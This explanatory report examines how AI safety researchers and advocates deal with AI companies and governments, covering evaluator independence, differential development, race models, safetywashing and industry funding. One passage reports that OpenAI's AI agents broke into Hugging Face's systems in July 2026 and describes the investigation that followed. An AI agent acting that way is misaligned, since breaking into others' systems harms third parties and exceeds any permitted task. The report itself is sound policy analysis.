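# How AI safety researchers and existential risk advocates should engage with governments and corporations

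## The question and the forms that engagement takes

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Existential risk is the risk of an event that would kill everyone or permanently wreck humanity's prospects. People who work on either must decide how to deal with the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and with the governments that regulate those companies, buy from them and might one day take them over. These institutions hold much of the money, information and power that the work needs, but their interests do not always favour caution.

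In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, posted on the discussion forum LessWrong, Luke Muehlhauser (2012) listed 25 strategic questions that he wanted answered. At the time, he ran the Singularity Institute, a small research charity in California, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His eighth question was how "x-risk reducers and AI safety researchers" should interact with governments and corporations, and whether Eric Drexler's dealings with the US government over molecular nanotechnology held any lessons for them.

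The list came without answers, but Muehlhauser had explained the question in two sentences of an earlier essay, *So You Want to Save the World*. He wrote that governments and corporations could fund work on existential risk but could also endanger the people who do it. AI developers, he wrote, would be unfriendly to some kinds of differential technological development (speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones), and governments might come under pressure to nationalise advanced AI research groups, including safety researchers, as human-level AI approached. The passage outlines much of the later argument, with one large omission, which is access. Muehlhauser did not suggest that safety researchers might need a company's permission to do their research at all.

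### Who the parties are

In the same essay, Muehlhauser advised most readers to give money to an organisation such as the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the only two he named. The field has since grown considerably. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) counts twelve members in the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of groups that test AI models. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are among the best-known testers, while MIRI now works on policy. Besides these independent research groups, there are campaign groups such as Humans First, whose chair, Amy Kremer, told reporters that AI companies face far fewer federal safeguards than other industries, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*. For Muehlhauser's question, an advocate is any person or organisation that tries, through research or campaigning, to change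 what companies or governments do about catastrophic risk from AI.

Philanthropic funders pay for much of this work. Bak-Coleman argues that many of the testing groups grew with money from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Maria Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have come under attack for their closeness to the movement.

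In this report, "AI companies" means the firms that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Governments have several roles. Britain tests models through its AI Security Institute (AISI). The American counterpart, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The American center gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Defence ministries are customers with their own demands, as the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed.

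People move between these camps. Bak-Coleman's example is Page Hedley, who heads Guidelight, another organisation in the evaluators' world. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, held a research fellowship at a Georgetown University centre and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a funder. Bak-Coleman presents such careers as evidence that the evaluators and the industry are too close. But one would also expect them in a young field with few experienced people, so they cannot by themselves show whose interests a person serves.

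### What each side gives and gets

Engagement takes five main forms, and in each of them both sides receive something.

| Form of engagement | What the advocate gets | What the company or government gets |
|---|---|---|
| Taking money (grants, contracts, gifts from a company's shareholders) | Salaries, equipment and computing power | Research it can use, goodwill, and some influence over which questions people study |
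| Taking a job or a board seat | Knowledge of unreleased systems and a voice in decisions | Scarce skills, a better name for safety, and a duty of confidentiality from the person who joins |
| Evaluating models with permission | Sight of models and records that outsiders cannot otherwise examine | Warning of faults, and an outside verdict it can show to regulators and the public |
| Serving in or advising a government | A route to people who can make binding rules, sometimes with access to secret information | Technical expertise that the civil service lacks |
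| Lobbying | A chance of rules that bind every company, including unwilling ones | For legislators, information and political support; for a company that lobbies on the same side, a hand in writing its own rules |

Safety organisations and companies can exchange a great deal through a single form of engagement. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that will assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what the assessors may receive: model checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), source code, training data, monitoring systems, and conversations with the engineers responsible. OpenAI gets outside help in finding failures it may have missed. It can also tell the public that it is keeping its promise to allow independent assessments,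 which it made under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact of September 2026 between the US president and the large AI firms. OpenAI also keeps a good deal of control. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that in many cases the company approves each member of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they may speak to.

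Some of the goods in the table's middle column are easier for an advocate to replace than others. A group that loses a funder can, at least in principle, look for another, but only the company that owns an unreleased model can provide access to it. Lobbying depends least on the companies' goodwill, although a lobbyist who knows nothing about what happens inside them will have trouble drafting a rule that works.

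### Independence, conflict of interest, capture and nationalisation

Independence is the ability to choose one's questions, reach any conclusion and publish it without losing what one needs to keep working. For example, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls with dummies inside and publishes the results. A bad result may infuriate the manufacturer, but the agency can still buy next year's model from a dealer.

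The last part of the definition, about what one needs to go on working, is easy to overlook. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, says that assessors who work inside AI companies should keep full control over what their reports say and whether to publish them, and should refuse any payment that depends on their findings. An evaluator could meet both conditions and still soften the findings. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, imagines one who does so because he fears that anything short of a glowing report will lose him a job offer and future invitations to evaluate. A rule can forbid the job offer, but the hope of another invitation is much harder to regulate, since anyone who wants to study the company again will have it.

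A conflict of interest is a financial, career or personal stake that could affect someone's judgement, whether or not it does. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, gives the example of an accountant who audits someone they have lived with or dated. Few people would accept such an audit, however honest the accountant, because readers could not tell whether the relationship had affected the figures. Saying that someone has a conflict of interest is therefore not an accusation of dishonesty. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges credits METR for its candour but concludes that it would fail the legal standard for auditors.

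Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators serve the regulated industry, or part of it, instead of the public. For example, a licensing board of practising dentists might forbid beauty salons to whiten teeth. The rule would certainly protect dentists' income, but the board may sincerely believe that it also protects patients. Capture is hard to prove because a rule that shuts out competitors can also be a sound safety rule. Inc. Russia reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia have made this charge about AI, saying that the oversight OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are now designing would mainly shield the market leaders from competition. Both men run companies with a commercial interest in the outcome, so their argument needs the same scrutiny as the one they attack.

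Nationalisation is the transfer of ownership or full control of a company to the state, as when Britain took over its railway companies in 1948. A state can instead build and keep its own enterprise. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, recalls that the US government built a dam and factories at Muscle Shoals on the Tennessee River during the First World War, that Henry Ford bid for them in 1921, and that Congress turned him down and later put the river's power under a public body, the Tennessee Valley Authority. A state can also hold a minority of a company's shares without nationalising it. According to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated the idea that the leading AI companies each give US sovereign funds five percent of their equity. That stake would give the state an interest in the companies'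 profits but not control of them. Others, including Spencer Ackerman (2026) in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, support full nationalisation. Ackerman likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction and objects to leaving it in private hands.

### Why the stakes rose between 2012 and 2026

When Muehlhauser wrote his list, there were few AI companies to engage with. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. A researcher worried about advanced AI needed little more than a modest grant, because the work was mostly mathematics and philosophy about systems that nobody had built.

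Allan Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, a research agenda from Oxford, wrote that leaders of governments and firms were asking for policy guidance while scholarly attention to the subject was still negligible. His acknowledgements suggest how small the circle was. He thanks Muehlhauser and singles out Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Some of the people on opposite sides of today's bargains were commenting on one another's drafts eight years ago.

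Two things have changed since then. The first is that the strongest systems now sit inside companies. Anyone with an account can question a released model for as long as the company allows it, but outsiders need the company's agreement to inspect the training data, try versions still in development or read the records of what the model did on the company's own machines. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is an example. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. Mother Jones reports that they began with two days on OpenAI's premises and were invited back twice, for a total of six days. There was so much material that they had to hand a large part of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement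 they rated as significantly worse than a human researcher's. The public learned a good deal from their report, but the timing depended on OpenAI's invitations.

The second change is that governments now treat these models as strategic assets. *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes this shift from commercial software as the crossing of a threshold. In June 2026, according to Inc. Russia, the US government put export restrictions on Anthropic because it feared vulnerabilities in the company's Fable model, and Anthropic closed access to the model for a time. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days that month because of the US government. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026)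 reports that in October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility".

State involvement of this kind also creates a problem of access. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that in August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models but did not publish it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Adam Conner (2026) described it in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* as effectively a licensing system and noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. An advocate who wants to criticise the American rules may therefore need a contact in government to learn what they are, much as a researcher needs a company's consent to study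 its models.

### Three stances

Advocates take three broad positions. Some partner, accepting access, jobs or money on negotiated terms, because they think the people closest to the systems have the best chance of finding faults and getting them fixed. The four organisations that signed with OpenAI have done this.

Others work from outside, looking to legislators, courts and public opinion to make companies do what they would not do voluntarily. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that the present course is highly likely to end in catastrophe. They favour an international halt to the development of dangerous systems, which only governments could impose. Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, has more immediate aims for the Congress elected in November 2026, such as better protection against the theft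 of AI models. He is encouraged by polling in which 67% of Americans say that AI is advancing too quickly and 2% say too slowly.

A third group refuses to take money from AI companies, work for them, or assess them on the companies' terms. They reason that participation lends a company credibility or speeds its work, and that whatever the advocate receives in return is too small or too easily withdrawn. Gyges gives one version of this premise, arguing that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, so METR's presence there would create the appearance of oversight but provide none.

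In practice, both groups and commentators combine these positions. A group may refuse a company's grant but advise a ministry, or accept access from one company while campaigning for a law that binds all of them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily let in credible assessors, but insisted that the terms fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

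## Whether helping a developer speeds up danger more than safety

A researcher who makes an AI company's model safer often makes it more useful too. Customers then pay more for it, and the company can spend the money on a more powerful successor. An advocate deciding whether to cooperate therefore has to compare how much sooner the work brings protection with how much sooner it brings danger.

### Differential technological development

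In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) introduced the term differential technological development because he doubted that bans could work. He argued that if a technology has large commercial potential, it is probably impossible to stop it everywhere, since many states act independently and surveillance is limited. A ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer can be useful even if a few factories ignore it, but a single breach of a ban on destructive self-replicating machines could kill everyone. Bostrom thought people could still influence how fast technologies arrive and perhaps in what order. He especially wanted to speed up those that reduce the hazards of others. In biology, for example, he favoured promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

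*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) broadened the idea beyond defence. It recommends advancing "defensive, safety, or substitute technologies". Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the paper, explains the three terms in *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter based partly on it. A defensive technology, such as a seat belt, protects people without changing the dangerous technology. A safety technology changes the dangerous technology itself, as the electronic locks on American nuclear weapons do. A substitute provides the same benefit with less risk, as solar panels do when they replace a coal-fired power station. In AI, better vaccines would be a defence against a model that can design pathogens, training the model to refuse such requests would be a safety technology, and a narrow tool for drug discovery might be a substitute. In a post announcing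 the paper, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues also saw merit in counting methods and the design of institutions as technologies, which would include much of the work of AI evaluators and policy researchers.

The principle does not automatically favour slowing AI down. In 2002 Bostrom argued that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) should come early, because humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway and superintelligence could help with other threats such as nanotechnology. He thought nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Sandberg reports that safety researchers still debate this argument. He also thinks the principle is hardest to apply to general-purpose technologies, of which AI is an extreme example, because their effects are mixed and difficult to predict.

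### The test as arithmetic

Suppose a project speeds up both a safeguard and a dangerous capability. The project helps if it brings the safeguard forward by more months than the capability, because that shortens the period in which the capability exists without the safeguard.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a safety team is considering a project. Without it, a company would have a model that can carry out a serious cyberattack on its own in month 30, and researchers would have a reliable way to prevent such attacks in month 36, leaving the world exposed for six months. The project would deliver the safeguard six months sooner (S = 6), but the same work would make the model better at long tasks and bring the dangerous version forward by two months (C = 2). The dangerous model would then arrive in month 28 and the safeguard in month 30, so the exposure would fall by four months,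 from six to two.

Now suppose a university group was working on the same safeguard and would have finished it four months after the safety team, in month 34. The project then brings the safeguard forward by only four months, so S is 4. Or suppose rival companies copy the improvement and build on it, so that someone has a dangerous model by month 25. Then C is 5, even though the company's own model arrives only two months sooner.

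| Case (invented numbers) | S | C | S − C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project as planned | 6 | 2 | +4 |
| Someone else would have produced the safeguard four months later | 4 | 2 | +2 |
| Rivals copy the capability gain | 6 | 5 | +1 |
| Both | 4 | 5 | −1 |

Neither change alone makes the project harmful, but together they do. The project's net effect changes sign where S and C are equal. Once the university group is taken into account, the project does more harm than good if rivals bring the danger forward by just over four months.

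The correction for what would have happened anyway also applies to C. If a rival would have discovered the same improvement one month later, and nobody builds on it any faster because of the project, then C is 1. People who defend their work by saying that someone else would have made the capability advance have to ask whether someone else would also have made the safety advance.

The test counts safeguards that the company may never install. It also treats every month as equally valuable, although a month of protection adds little if the safeguard would have arrived well before the danger anyway. C is also easy to underestimate. Sandberg recalls that Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his 1960s work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military use for it. American engineers translated it and drew on it for the stealth bomber.

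In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) use the term "capabilities externalities" for the general capabilities that a safety project adds as a side effect. They ask researchers to improve the ratio of safety to capability, and suggest that the more cautious try to add no general capabilities at all. One reason for caution is that estimates can be badly wrong. For example, a small project might have an estimated S = 2 and C = 0.5, and a large one S = 10 and C = 6. The large project looks better, with a net gain of 4 months against 1.5. But if both teams have overestimated their safety gains by a factor of two, the small project still gains half a month, while the large one loses a month.

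### What happens when developers race

In the example, the company's precautions stayed the same whatever its rivals did. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which competition changes them. Each of n teams trying to build the first powerful AI has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

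Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than watching an equally careful rival win, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The cost is the added risk of disaster if the team does win, which is ε multiplied by its 1/n chance of winning. The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

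s = µ/(en), or complete safety if µ is at least en.

Danger therefore increases with the number of teams and the enmity between them. A higher µ reduces it, because ability then matters more and a team gains relatively little by dropping its precautions.

Knowledge also raises the chance of disaster. The table gives that chance when µ = 2 and e = 1, calculated from the formulas that Armstrong and his co-authors derive.

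| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

When every team's ability is public, the leading team chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. A leader with a close rival therefore takes almost no precautions, though it might have been more careful if it had not known about the rival. There are exceptions to both patterns. If teams know only their own ability and µ is high enough, adding teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals. When µ and enmity are both low, it can also be safer for teams to know everyone's ability than only their own.

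The formula for the leader implies that a researcher's effect on the risk depends on which team they help. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.6, the chance of disaster is 40%. A researcher who improves the runner-up's model and narrows the lead to 0.3 raises that chance to 70%, even if the runner-up never wins. Helping the leader would widen the gap and lower the risk. A company that claims to be both ahead and careful could cite this in its favour. Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss research teams that want to race ahead because they believe their own motives are the purest, and reply that it is highly doubtful whether anyone can reliably keep a large lead. In the race model, moreover, all the teams have the same motives, and the leader is careful only because its lead allows it to be.

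These results depend on strong assumptions. The model assumes that one team wins, that only the winner's precautions matter, and that safety always slows a team down. It also assumes that teams calculate the odds correctly, feel the same enmity towards each other, and have abilities drawn independently from the same range. Real companies release one model after another, disagree about how large the risk is, and sometimes find that a safer product sells better. The exact percentages are therefore of little use as forecasts. The link between a narrow lead and weak precautions seems more robust, since it requires only that safety takes some time and that teams are worse off if they lose. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest reducing enmity and the number of teams, for example through joint projects or mergers.

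### Whether safety scores measure safety

An estimate of S has to start from what would have happened without the project, and AI models improve every year even if nobody works on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines how much of the apparent progress on safety is this general improvement. The title refers to the practice of presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

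They first gathered the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Using principal component analysis, a technique that finds the direction in which scores vary most, they reduced each model's results to one number, its capabilities score. This number captured about 71% of the variation between the models. They then ran the models on safety benchmarks, reversing the scoring where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model. Finally, they measured the correlation between each benchmark and the capabilities score, using Spearman's correlation, which compares the order in which two measures rank the models. A figure near 100% means more capable models nearly always score as safer, and a negative figure means they tend to score as less safe.

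| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts; used in research on supervising very capable AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
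| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get round a model's safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, lower than the correlation of ETHICS and TruthfulQA with general capability. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measure capability. A company can raise its scores on those just by training a bigger model.

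A property that improves with scale will probably improve without help from safety researchers, so S is small. If they raise the score by making the model more capable overall, C may be large. Work to reduce sycophancy or dangerous biological knowledge is more likely to add to S, because ordinary progress was making those problems worse.

Companies have already used the weaker measures to advertise safety. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions whose answers are clear from the context, which its designers meant only as a comparison for the ambiguous ones. Scores on these clear questions have a 76.8% correlation with capability, and Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting improvement on them as a safety result. They attribute safetywashing partly to public relations, which matters more when regulators are watching, and partly to researchers who describe capability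 work as safety to win grants. They also blame reputation, because people tend to label anything a well-known safety team publishes as safety research.

The study's correlations across models cannot show how a particular method works. Someone might raise a TruthfulQA score by making a model more honest, even if most higher scores come from greater knowledge. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation does not prove that a benchmark is good. They also left out several fields without established benchmarks, including transparency (the effort to understand what happens inside a model), so "around half" does not describe safety research as a whole.

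The figures are also two years old and come from models such as Llama 3 70B, which is far weaker than today's best, and correlations can change. Ren and colleagues suggest that ANLI, a set of language questions that people wrote to fool earlier models, may once have measured something distinct, but by 2024 its scores closely followed general capability. A researcher relying on a benchmark now should recalculate its correlation with general capability using current models.

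### The dispute over human feedback

The best-known disputed case is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those judgements, then adjust the original model until its answers earn high predicted ratings. The method appealed to safety researchers because people can often recognise a better answer even though nobody can write down everything that people want from an AI system.

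Customers also want a model that does what they ask. Researchers had developed the method partly to keep AI under control, but it also helped turn a text predictor into something millions of people would use. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and the product's success brought money and competitors into the field.

Hendrycks and Mazeika made their criticism before ChatGPT appeared, when developers were training models on people's preferences about tasks such as summarising, answering questions and writing code. Some described this as teaching "human values", but users prefer smarter models, so training on their preferences can simply make a model more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika would rather researchers modelled lasting moral values, such as the worth of friendship or knowledge.

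Measurements by Ren and colleagues partly support this criticism. Scores on MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, a public contest in which users vote for the better of two answers, both rose with general capability. Some of the best base models, which had not gone through chat training, beat many chat models on MT-Bench. Chat models were also worse calibrated than base models, meaning their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right. But chat training involves several steps, so one cannot blame human feedback alone for the difference.

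Defenders of the method can point out that it gave developers a practical way to make models follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Without it, companies might have released powerful models that were harder to direct. Defenders can also argue that companies would have adopted it anyway. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves provide some evidence for this, noting that search engines, advertising and translation systems already learned from human feedback.

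If companies were about to adopt the method for commercial reasons, safety researchers did little to speed up capability. They also did little to speed up safety, because the same method would have given models the ability to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who claims the researchers' work did much good and little harm has to show that companies would have found the method's commercial uses on their own but missed its protective ones. That is possible, since a company with no safety staff might have trained its model to be helpful and paid little attention to what it should refuse, but nobody can test it now. The dispute does give a reason not to accept user satisfaction as a measure of safety.

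### The case against safety work at companies, and the replies

Some critics think that technical safety work for AI companies, whether by employees or outsiders, does more harm than good. An unreliable model is difficult to sell, so making it reliable removes an obstacle to growth. The revenue pays for larger models, and rivals copy whatever worked. A well-regarded safety team also makes the company look responsible, which may help it avoid stricter laws and attract idealistic engineers. Hendrycks and Mazeika mention a related worry, that safety work creates a false sense of security and leads companies to release models sooner. They accept that researchers should guard against this.

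This criticism is persuasive for improvements that customers would pay for, such as fewer factual errors. It applies much less to removing a model's knowledge of how to make pathogens more dangerous, because few customers will pay extra for that.

One reply is that researchers need strong models because some dangers do not appear in weak ones. For example, nobody could have used the models of 2022 to study the kind of coordination seen in the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Hendrycks and Mazeika rejected this reply in 2022, arguing that plenty of neglected safety problems did not require stronger models. That is harder to defend today. Their other argument, that safety researchers can let the rest of the field advance capability and then study the results, is still more convincing. The need to examine strong models justifies asking a company for access, and perhaps accepting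 awkward conditions in return, but not helping to build the next model.

Another reply is that the company will go ahead with or without the researcher. This can reduce C almost to zero for an ordinary engineering task that many people could do, but the reply is less convincing when the researcher has a rare skill or an original idea. Sandberg observes that when many groups independently judge a harmful project, one mistaken group is enough to launch it, so restraint by the others may achieve little. But a protective project also needs only one willing sponsor, even if everyone else wrongly turns it down. A researcher whose best idea is mostly protective therefore does not have to offer it first to the company with the largest budget.

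A more hopeful reply is that safer products set norms. Once one company shows that a safeguard works and costs little, its rivals and regulators may come to expect it. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite an estimate that engineers make about 75% of safety-critical decisions early in a system's development, and warn that adding safety later can be expensive or impossible. They also expect decision-makers in a crisis to use whatever methods already exist.

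The race model gives this reply some support. A company gains less by dropping a safeguard that barely slows it down, which has much the same effect as a higher µ. With five teams, maximum enmity and no information, raising µ from 2 to 3 lowers the chance of disaster from 60% to 40%. Armstrong and his co-authors thought that the technology would largely determine µ, but they suggested steering research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage. On this view, a safety researcher can help a company most by reducing how much precautions slow its work, and then publishing the method so that rivals can use it too.

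### How sponsors pull research towards capability

A sponsor who sincerely cares about safety may still choose the wrong projects. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a manager can fund one of two proposals. Proposal A has S = 6 and C = 1, and proposal B has S = 4 and C = 5. By the test, A gains five months and B loses one. But the manager also needs revenue, and values a month of capability as highly as a month of safety. To the manager, A is worth 7 and B is worth 9, so B gets the funding. Researchers soon notice which proposals win and write more like B.

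Customers reinforce this preference. A bank will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes in its accounts, but it has little reason to pay for one that is less likely to help a stranger build a weapon, because most of the benefit goes to other people. An AI company that follows its customers will therefore invest more in reliability than in preventing catastrophes.

Governments have a similar problem with military advantage. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom treated a development that helps attack and defence equally as neutral for security, unless a country "we identify as responsible" makes it. In that case, he thought it useful for staying ahead of potential enemies. Most governments consider themselves responsible, so a defence ministry could use this exception to justify almost any improvement in capability, and so could its rival. Cybersecurity is an obvious place for this to happen, since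 a model that finds flaws in software can help people repair or exploit them. Sandberg accepts that differential development fails when the parties believe that one side's gain is the other's loss.

Military sponsors may also neglect a safeguard after paying for it. The locks on American nuclear weapons were supposed to prevent unauthorised use, but according to Sandberg, the armed forces resented them, installation lagged for many years, and someone may have deliberately set the codes to a row of zeros. A lock with a code like that adds almost nothing to S, however well designed it is.

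### Signs of a good project

A researcher with a proposal can first check whether the problem it addresses shrinks as models become more capable. If it does, the company will probably solve most of it without help. Problems that persist or get worse with scale, as sycophancy did in the 2024 measurements, are more promising to work on.

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring how much the method improves the safety goal and how much it improves general ability on standard tests. Testing the same model before and after applying the method helps separate the method's effects from those of switching to a newer model. If the safety score rises and the general scores barely move, C is likely to be low. This check can miss indirect effects, such as when a safeguard adds no ability but lets the company sell the model to hospitals.

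It also helps to find out who else is working on the problem. If the company's product team already has a budget and a deadline for it, an outside safety researcher will probably speed up the result by only a few weeks. Hendrycks and Mazeika expect problems to be neglected when they don't fit short-term corporate incentives or concern only rare disasters, and one person can make a larger difference on those problems.

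Researchers can learn what a sponsor wants from the terms of the work. They might ask whether the sponsor would still pay if the project produced no gain in capability, and whether the team may publish the safeguard while withholding any training technique that rivals could use to build stronger models. It is a bad sign if the company wants to keep the safeguard to itself and release the stronger model. A commitment in advance to install the safeguard when it passes an agreed test, even if that means losing some speed or sales, is more encouraging.

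Finally, the researcher should write down S and C, however rough the guesses, and repeat the calculation with S halved and C doubled. The project in the first example, with S = 6 and C = 2, fails this check because S becomes 3 and C becomes 4. Failing need not rule the project out, but the researcher would want a much better reason to think rivals cannot copy the result.

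## Money from AI companies and their shareholders

A project can pass that check and still leave the researcher dependent on its funder. AI companies and their shareholders are obvious sources of funding because they have a lot of money and often say they want safety research done. They fund it in several ways, some of which leave them more control than others.

### The routes the money takes

With a direct grant, a company chooses a researcher or university group and pays for a period of work. The company usually has no control over the findings, but it decides whether to fund the recipient again. A contract gives the company more power because it can specify what the researcher will deliver, who will own the work and what the researcher may say about it in public.

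Companies also give computing time, free use of their models or early access to new ones. A small group may value these more than cash, but a company can quickly cut off a researcher's access, whereas money already paid to a university stays there.

Several companies can pool their money in one fund. One example is the AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Philanthropists have also contributed to the fund. Pooling protects a grantee that angers one company, but it doesn't protect against interests that all the companies share, such as avoiding expensive regulation, so it matters a lot who picks the projects.

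*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) describes how American cigarette makers also pooled money, setting up a joint council in the 1950s to pay independent scientists to study smoking and health. Distinguished scientists sat on its advisory board, and by 1986 it had awarded $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. But the people who approved the grants were usually lawyers, who turned down proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. Most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco.

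A company foundation has its own board and a charitable purpose, but if its endowment is mostly company shares, as the OpenAI Foundation's is, its budget still depends on the company's value. Gifts from employees and early investors have the same weakness. These donors make their own choices, and some are more worried about AI than the company's managers are, but much of their wealth is company stock.

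### How money influences research without orders

A sponsor can influence research just by choosing which questions to fund. Coca-Cola has funded extensive research on the link between obesity and lack of exercise. The link is real, but studying it draws attention away from sugar. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls this "industrial distraction". In AI, a company could pay generously for studies of how criminals misuse its models and nothing for research on whether it should train the next one.

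A sponsor can also choose which side to fund when researchers already disagree. Suppose ten groups study whether a monitoring system catches misbehaving AI agents. Five use a test the system usually passes, and five use one it usually fails. Each group publishes one paper a year. If a company funds the first five so that each can afford to publish three papers a year, favourable papers rise from half of the total to three-quarters, although nobody has cheated or changed their mind. Bak-Coleman and his co-authors describe a real case from cardiology, where drug companies funded and promoted scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective. Many of those scientists became leading figures in the field.

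Researchers who hope for another grant may censor themselves, and a funder's occasional punishments help them guess what to avoid. Abdalla and Abdalla report that Imperial Tobacco stopped sponsoring an annual conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty after law students helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. This kind of influence is very hard to measure because it would require counting the papers that researchers decided not to write.

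A sponsor that controls the data has influence even over researchers who take no money. For a study of the 2020 US election, Meta let academics work with its data but required its approval for every experimental design. The study's independent observer called this "independence by permission". During the study, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content and did not disclose them when the first results came out. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to a factory fitting air filters only while someone measures its pollution.

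They also found that statistical standards varied with the question. In one internal study, Meta's researchers counted a benefit to users' well-being as significant if chance would produce such a result less than 10% of the time. The election study used a stricter standard, which corrected for the number of effects it tested. People who left the platform were 2.6% less likely to vote for Donald Trump. The probability of such a result by chance was 1.5% before the correction and 7.6% after it, so the study did not count it as significant. The correction is good practice, but the same result would have been significant under the internal study's 10% standard.

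Finally, a company can delay results or keep them private. Academics who joined an earlier data-sharing programme with Facebook waited almost two years for the data, and discovered only after publishing several papers that a large group of users was missing from it. Nothing suggests that Facebook intended either problem, but it had little reason to hurry.

### Evidence from drug trials

Medicine has the best measurements of how sponsorship affects research, because thousands of trials cover similar questions and have disclosed funders. The standard summary is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

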